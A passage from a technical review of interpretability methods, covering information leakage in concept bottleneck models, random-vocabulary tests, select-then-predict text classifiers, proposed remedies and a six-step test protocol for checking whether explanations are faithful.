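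Havasi and colleagues tested the effect of putting less weight on the concepts when training on the bird photographs. They counted an image's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right. When they cut the weight from 1 to 0.1, species accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.7% while concept accuracy stayed at about 48%, so the improvement can't have come from better concepts. At a weight of 0.01, species accuracy was 82.1% and concept accuracy was only 0.1%.

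They then replaced the estimated concepts with correct ones. This should help a network that relies on concepts, but it quickly made the jointly trained networks worse, as in the example with g. Networks that passed on only yes/no values improved.

Researchers have since developed direct measures of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two. The first is how much more information a concept's score carries about the answer than the concept's true value does, and the second makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. For the score s1 above, with g as the answer, the first measure would be one full bit. On this measure, the ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept units scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored 0.002, which makes it appear almost free of leakage, but its score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from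 its concepts. These figures come from one training run per design, but the fourth result follows from how the model is built. A low leakage score therefore needs a separate check that the prediction depends on the concepts at all.

### Random words as concepts

Even if the concept units carry everything the prediction needs, their names can still be meaningless. The simplest test is to replace the names with nonsense. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. One vocabulary was random strings of letters, and the other was words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, both vocabularies gave over 85% accuracy. The explanation of a prediction might then list "jurisprudentes" and "fifth"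 as its top concepts.

This works because many such models calculate the concepts and then the answer using only weighted sums. Suppose an image network produces two activations, a and b, and the best score for some class is 3a − b. The concept layer computes

jurisprudentes = a + b

fifth = a − b

The final layer can then use jurisprudentes + 2 · fifth, which equals 3a − b. Any other pair of concepts would work as well, provided one can recover a and b from them. The two layers together compute a single weighted sum of the original activations, and the concepts' names don't affect the prediction.

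Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A network may have thousands of activations that vary in only a few hundred independent directions. If those directions form a flat subspace with m dimensions, then m random concepts are enough to rebuild the activations exactly, even after a function such as tanh has squashed the concept scores. A final classifier flexible enough to undo the squashing can therefore match the original network's predictions using meaningless concepts. The proof assumes a perfectly flat subspace, which real activations only approximate, but it explains why random concepts do so well in practice. Random SAE baselines did similarly well.

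Rounding helps less here than in the example with g. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by random cuts through the space of images, so that each concept recorded only which side of a cut an image fell on. They again asked whether a digit was odd or even, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes/no values | Accuracy with unrounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
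| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the images directly got 99%. Rounding removed much of the extra information, but 100 yes/no answers about an image still distinguish it fairly well from other images, even if no single answer means anything to a person. Real concept layers can also hold far more information than the label requires. Eight yes/no answers are enough to identify one of 200 bird species, and the bird networks have 112 units. Rounded concepts can carry more information than the true concepts only if some of them are wrong, because the pattern of mistakes can then carry information too.

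So high accuracy isn't evidence that sensible names are correct, though they may still be. Direct evidence about the names is mixed. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested CLIP, a vision-language model that many of these methods use to label concepts, by comparing its scores for images of the same class with and without a visible concept. CLIP failed to score the images with the concept higher in 40 to 50% of cases, where random guessing would fail in 50%. Its scores seem to depend on whether a concept usually goes with the class, so a unit trained on its labels may be detecting the class instead of the concept it is named after.

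Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two ways names can be wrong even without leakage. The concept examples may come from a different collection of images, where "striped" doesn't look the way it does in the task. One warning sign, which is easy to check, is that a simple classifier can tell the two collections apart. The labels may also contain systematic errors. If a labeling model always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, the unit for "clouds" will learn to detect sky, whereas random labeling errors tend to cancel out in training.

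### Models that select words and then predict from them

Explainers that learned to pass answers to their predictors also did work that the explanation didn't show. Text classifiers with this design are called select-then-predict models. Their explainer, the selector, passes only some of the words to the predictor. Many researchers have treated the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the words were really what mattered.

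A separate classifier tried to predict the outcome from only the pattern of selected positions, without any of the words. On news articles in four categories, where guessing gives 25%, it got 35 to 42% right for three select-then-predict designs. On long film reviews with two possible answers, it got 69% right for one design and 54% for another. Length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters also predicted the outcome slightly better when they came from the selected words than from the full text.

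Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used these signals. Important words may tend to come early in some kinds of article, which would make positions informative without any hidden code. But the design doesn't prevent such a code, and training the selector and predictor separately didn't reduce the figures to chance.

A selection can mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative and passes on only "disappointed". The predictor then also classifies the review as negative. The explanation looks reasonable and accurately shows the predictor's input, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the outcome. The decision happened in the selector,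 which the explanation doesn't cover. Optimizing a network against an explanation can make the explanation misleading, because training rewards anything that improves the score.

These models also had error rates 0 to 199% higher than those of similar models that read the whole text, depending on the design and dataset.

The proposed remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor first decides from the full text, and the selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision. This does not reduce accuracy, but the selected words are now only evidence for the decision and may not include everything that led to it. If "disappointed" alone also gives a negative result, it would pass the check even if "Iran" had caused the original decision. Someone who wants to know whether "Iran" mattered still has to replace the word and see whether the result changes.

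### Remedies for leakage and what they cost

The simplest remedy for leakage in concept bottlenecks is to round each concept to yes or no. In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiment, a network with yes/no concepts identified 79.5% of species, compared with 82.7% for the best leaky network, and it got all the concepts right far more often. Part of its success may come from the layer that turns concepts into species, which was more powerful in the yes/no networks. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that yes/no concepts reduce leakage but don't eliminate it.

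Some of the lost accuracy comes from estimating each concept separately, which can lead a network to predict that an animal has both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore had the network estimate the concepts one after another, basing each estimate partly on the earlier ones. This raised accuracy on species to 81.7%, and the network got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of images. By their timings, training took about five times as long as for an ordinary bottleneck on the birds and seven times as long on hospital records.

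If important concepts are missing, no amount of care with the remaining ones will recover the information. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel for this case, a set of unnamed yes/no units that learn whatever the named concepts leave out. They can then calculate a completeness score:

completeness = information about the answer in the concepts / information in the concepts and the image together

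A score of 1 means the image adds nothing to the concepts, and a low score means important concepts are missing. The network can also predict without the side channel when a user needs an answer based only on named concepts. On the hospital records, training with the channel took about 19 times as long as training the ordinary bottleneck, though on the birds the channel added little to the time needed to estimate concepts in sequence.

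Another approach is to keep graded scores but remove the leaked information from them. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues report in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* that they did this using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different units switched off at random. The computation required grows with the number of runs.

To fix models whose concept names make no difference, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the part that calculates the concepts, so that the layers no longer collapse into one weighted sum. Using random words as concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the 100-class photographs. With sensible concepts the model got 82.3%, or 85.5% when it was also trained to imitate an unrestricted classifier, which got 91.3%. On a harder set of scenes, the gap between the model and the unrestricted classifier was 12 points.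 The gap almost disappeared with a stronger image network, where the best bottleneck got 96.1% and the unrestricted classifier 96.6%.

The 25-point drop shows that the vocabulary now matters. But accuracy is still about 57%, far above the 1% expected from guessing, so meaningless concepts still carry a lot of information. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their models need further tests for leakage, especially those that learned by imitation. A small accuracy gap could mean that the concepts are nearly complete or that they leak a lot of information.

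### Whether all leakage should go

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against the usual view that any leakage makes a model less interpretable. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and its explanations will accurately describe poor predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A strict model, whose second part learned from correct concept values, identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid with 500 extra, unnamed units reached 73.3% and recognized the 22 concepts almost equally well. Correcting the named concepts in such hybrids often has little effect on their predictions, because the unnamed units already contain the answer. To prevent this, training included a second task loss, calculated after setting every named concept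 to its true value. The hybrid then responded well to corrections. Adding the same loss to a different concept model lengthened its training by only about 10%.

The argument depends on keeping the extra information separate from the part a user changes. In the earlier example, an image with c = 0 and g = 1 has scores of 0.2 and 0.1. Setting both scores to 1 erases g, but adding 0.7 to both corrects c and keeps g, because the difference between the scores stays the same. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation keeps information the concepts miss and a user can change each concept without disturbing the rest.

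To check that the hybrid still used concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid and the strict model shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two strict models trained from different starting points. Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0. The overlap is good evidence that the named concepts matter in the hybrid, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the prediction, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The 26 extra points of accuracy must also come largely from information that the names don't describe.

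Whether the hybrid is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist who wants to correct a model's reading of a joint can use the hybrid and would be right to prefer it to a much less accurate model. Someone who has to rule out a forbidden reason, such as race in a bail decision, can't rely on it, because the reason could be in any of the unnamed units. In both cases, a separate set of unnamed units is better than hidden signals in the named ones, because a researcher can switch off the unnamed units and measure what they contributed.

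### A test protocol

Someone who receives a network trained to fit its explanation could run the following tests, after deciding what result would count as a pass on each. Tests that involve retraining need several runs with different random starting values to show how much the results vary by chance.

1. Shuffle the concept labels. Give each training example the concept labels of another example, retrain, and compare accuracy on the task. If accuracy hardly falls, the network doesn't need the concepts to be right. For a network that is too expensive to retrain, shuffle the names among the finished units and repeat whatever rating supported them. The real names should score much higher.
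2. Use a random vocabulary. Replace the concepts with the same number of random strings or words from an unrelated subject, and repeat the whole procedure, including the labeling. Tapli and colleagues want this comparison to become standard. The evidence for the real vocabulary is the difference between the two results, and a model that does equally well with Roman law has given no reason to believe its names.
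3. Set a nonsense task. Choose a target that the true concepts can't predict, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with the missing 4s and 5s, and train only the final part of the network to predict it from the concept scores. Any accuracy above chance measures how much else the scores carry. For circuits, the equivalent is a rule that the network never learned, such as the "is" and "when" task that pruning managed to solve.
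4. Make interventions that training didn't include. Hold back some concepts, combinations of concepts and strengths of change, write down the predicted effects, and then test them on the complete network. Report the worst errors as well as the average. Some of the changes should be to things that the explanation calls irrelevant, such as replacing "Iran" in a review where only "disappointed" was selected.
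5. Check the residual. Remove everything the explanation doesn't name, including unnamed units, and measure how well the network still performs the task. Then restore it and remove the named part instead. If performance survives the second removal but not the first, the work is happening outside the explanation. Rounding the named scores shows how much of the remaining performance depends on their exact values.
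6. Evaluate the explanation with a method that training didn't use. If training rewarded accurate concept scores, for example, find out which parts of the image affect them. When *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* did this with the bird networks, the unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the one for leg color didn't depend on the legs. Such maps of the image have faults of their own, so a researcher should confirm the result by covering the legs or changing their color. The alternative method also has to look where training had no reason to tidy up, such as the weak activations in models with softmax linear units.
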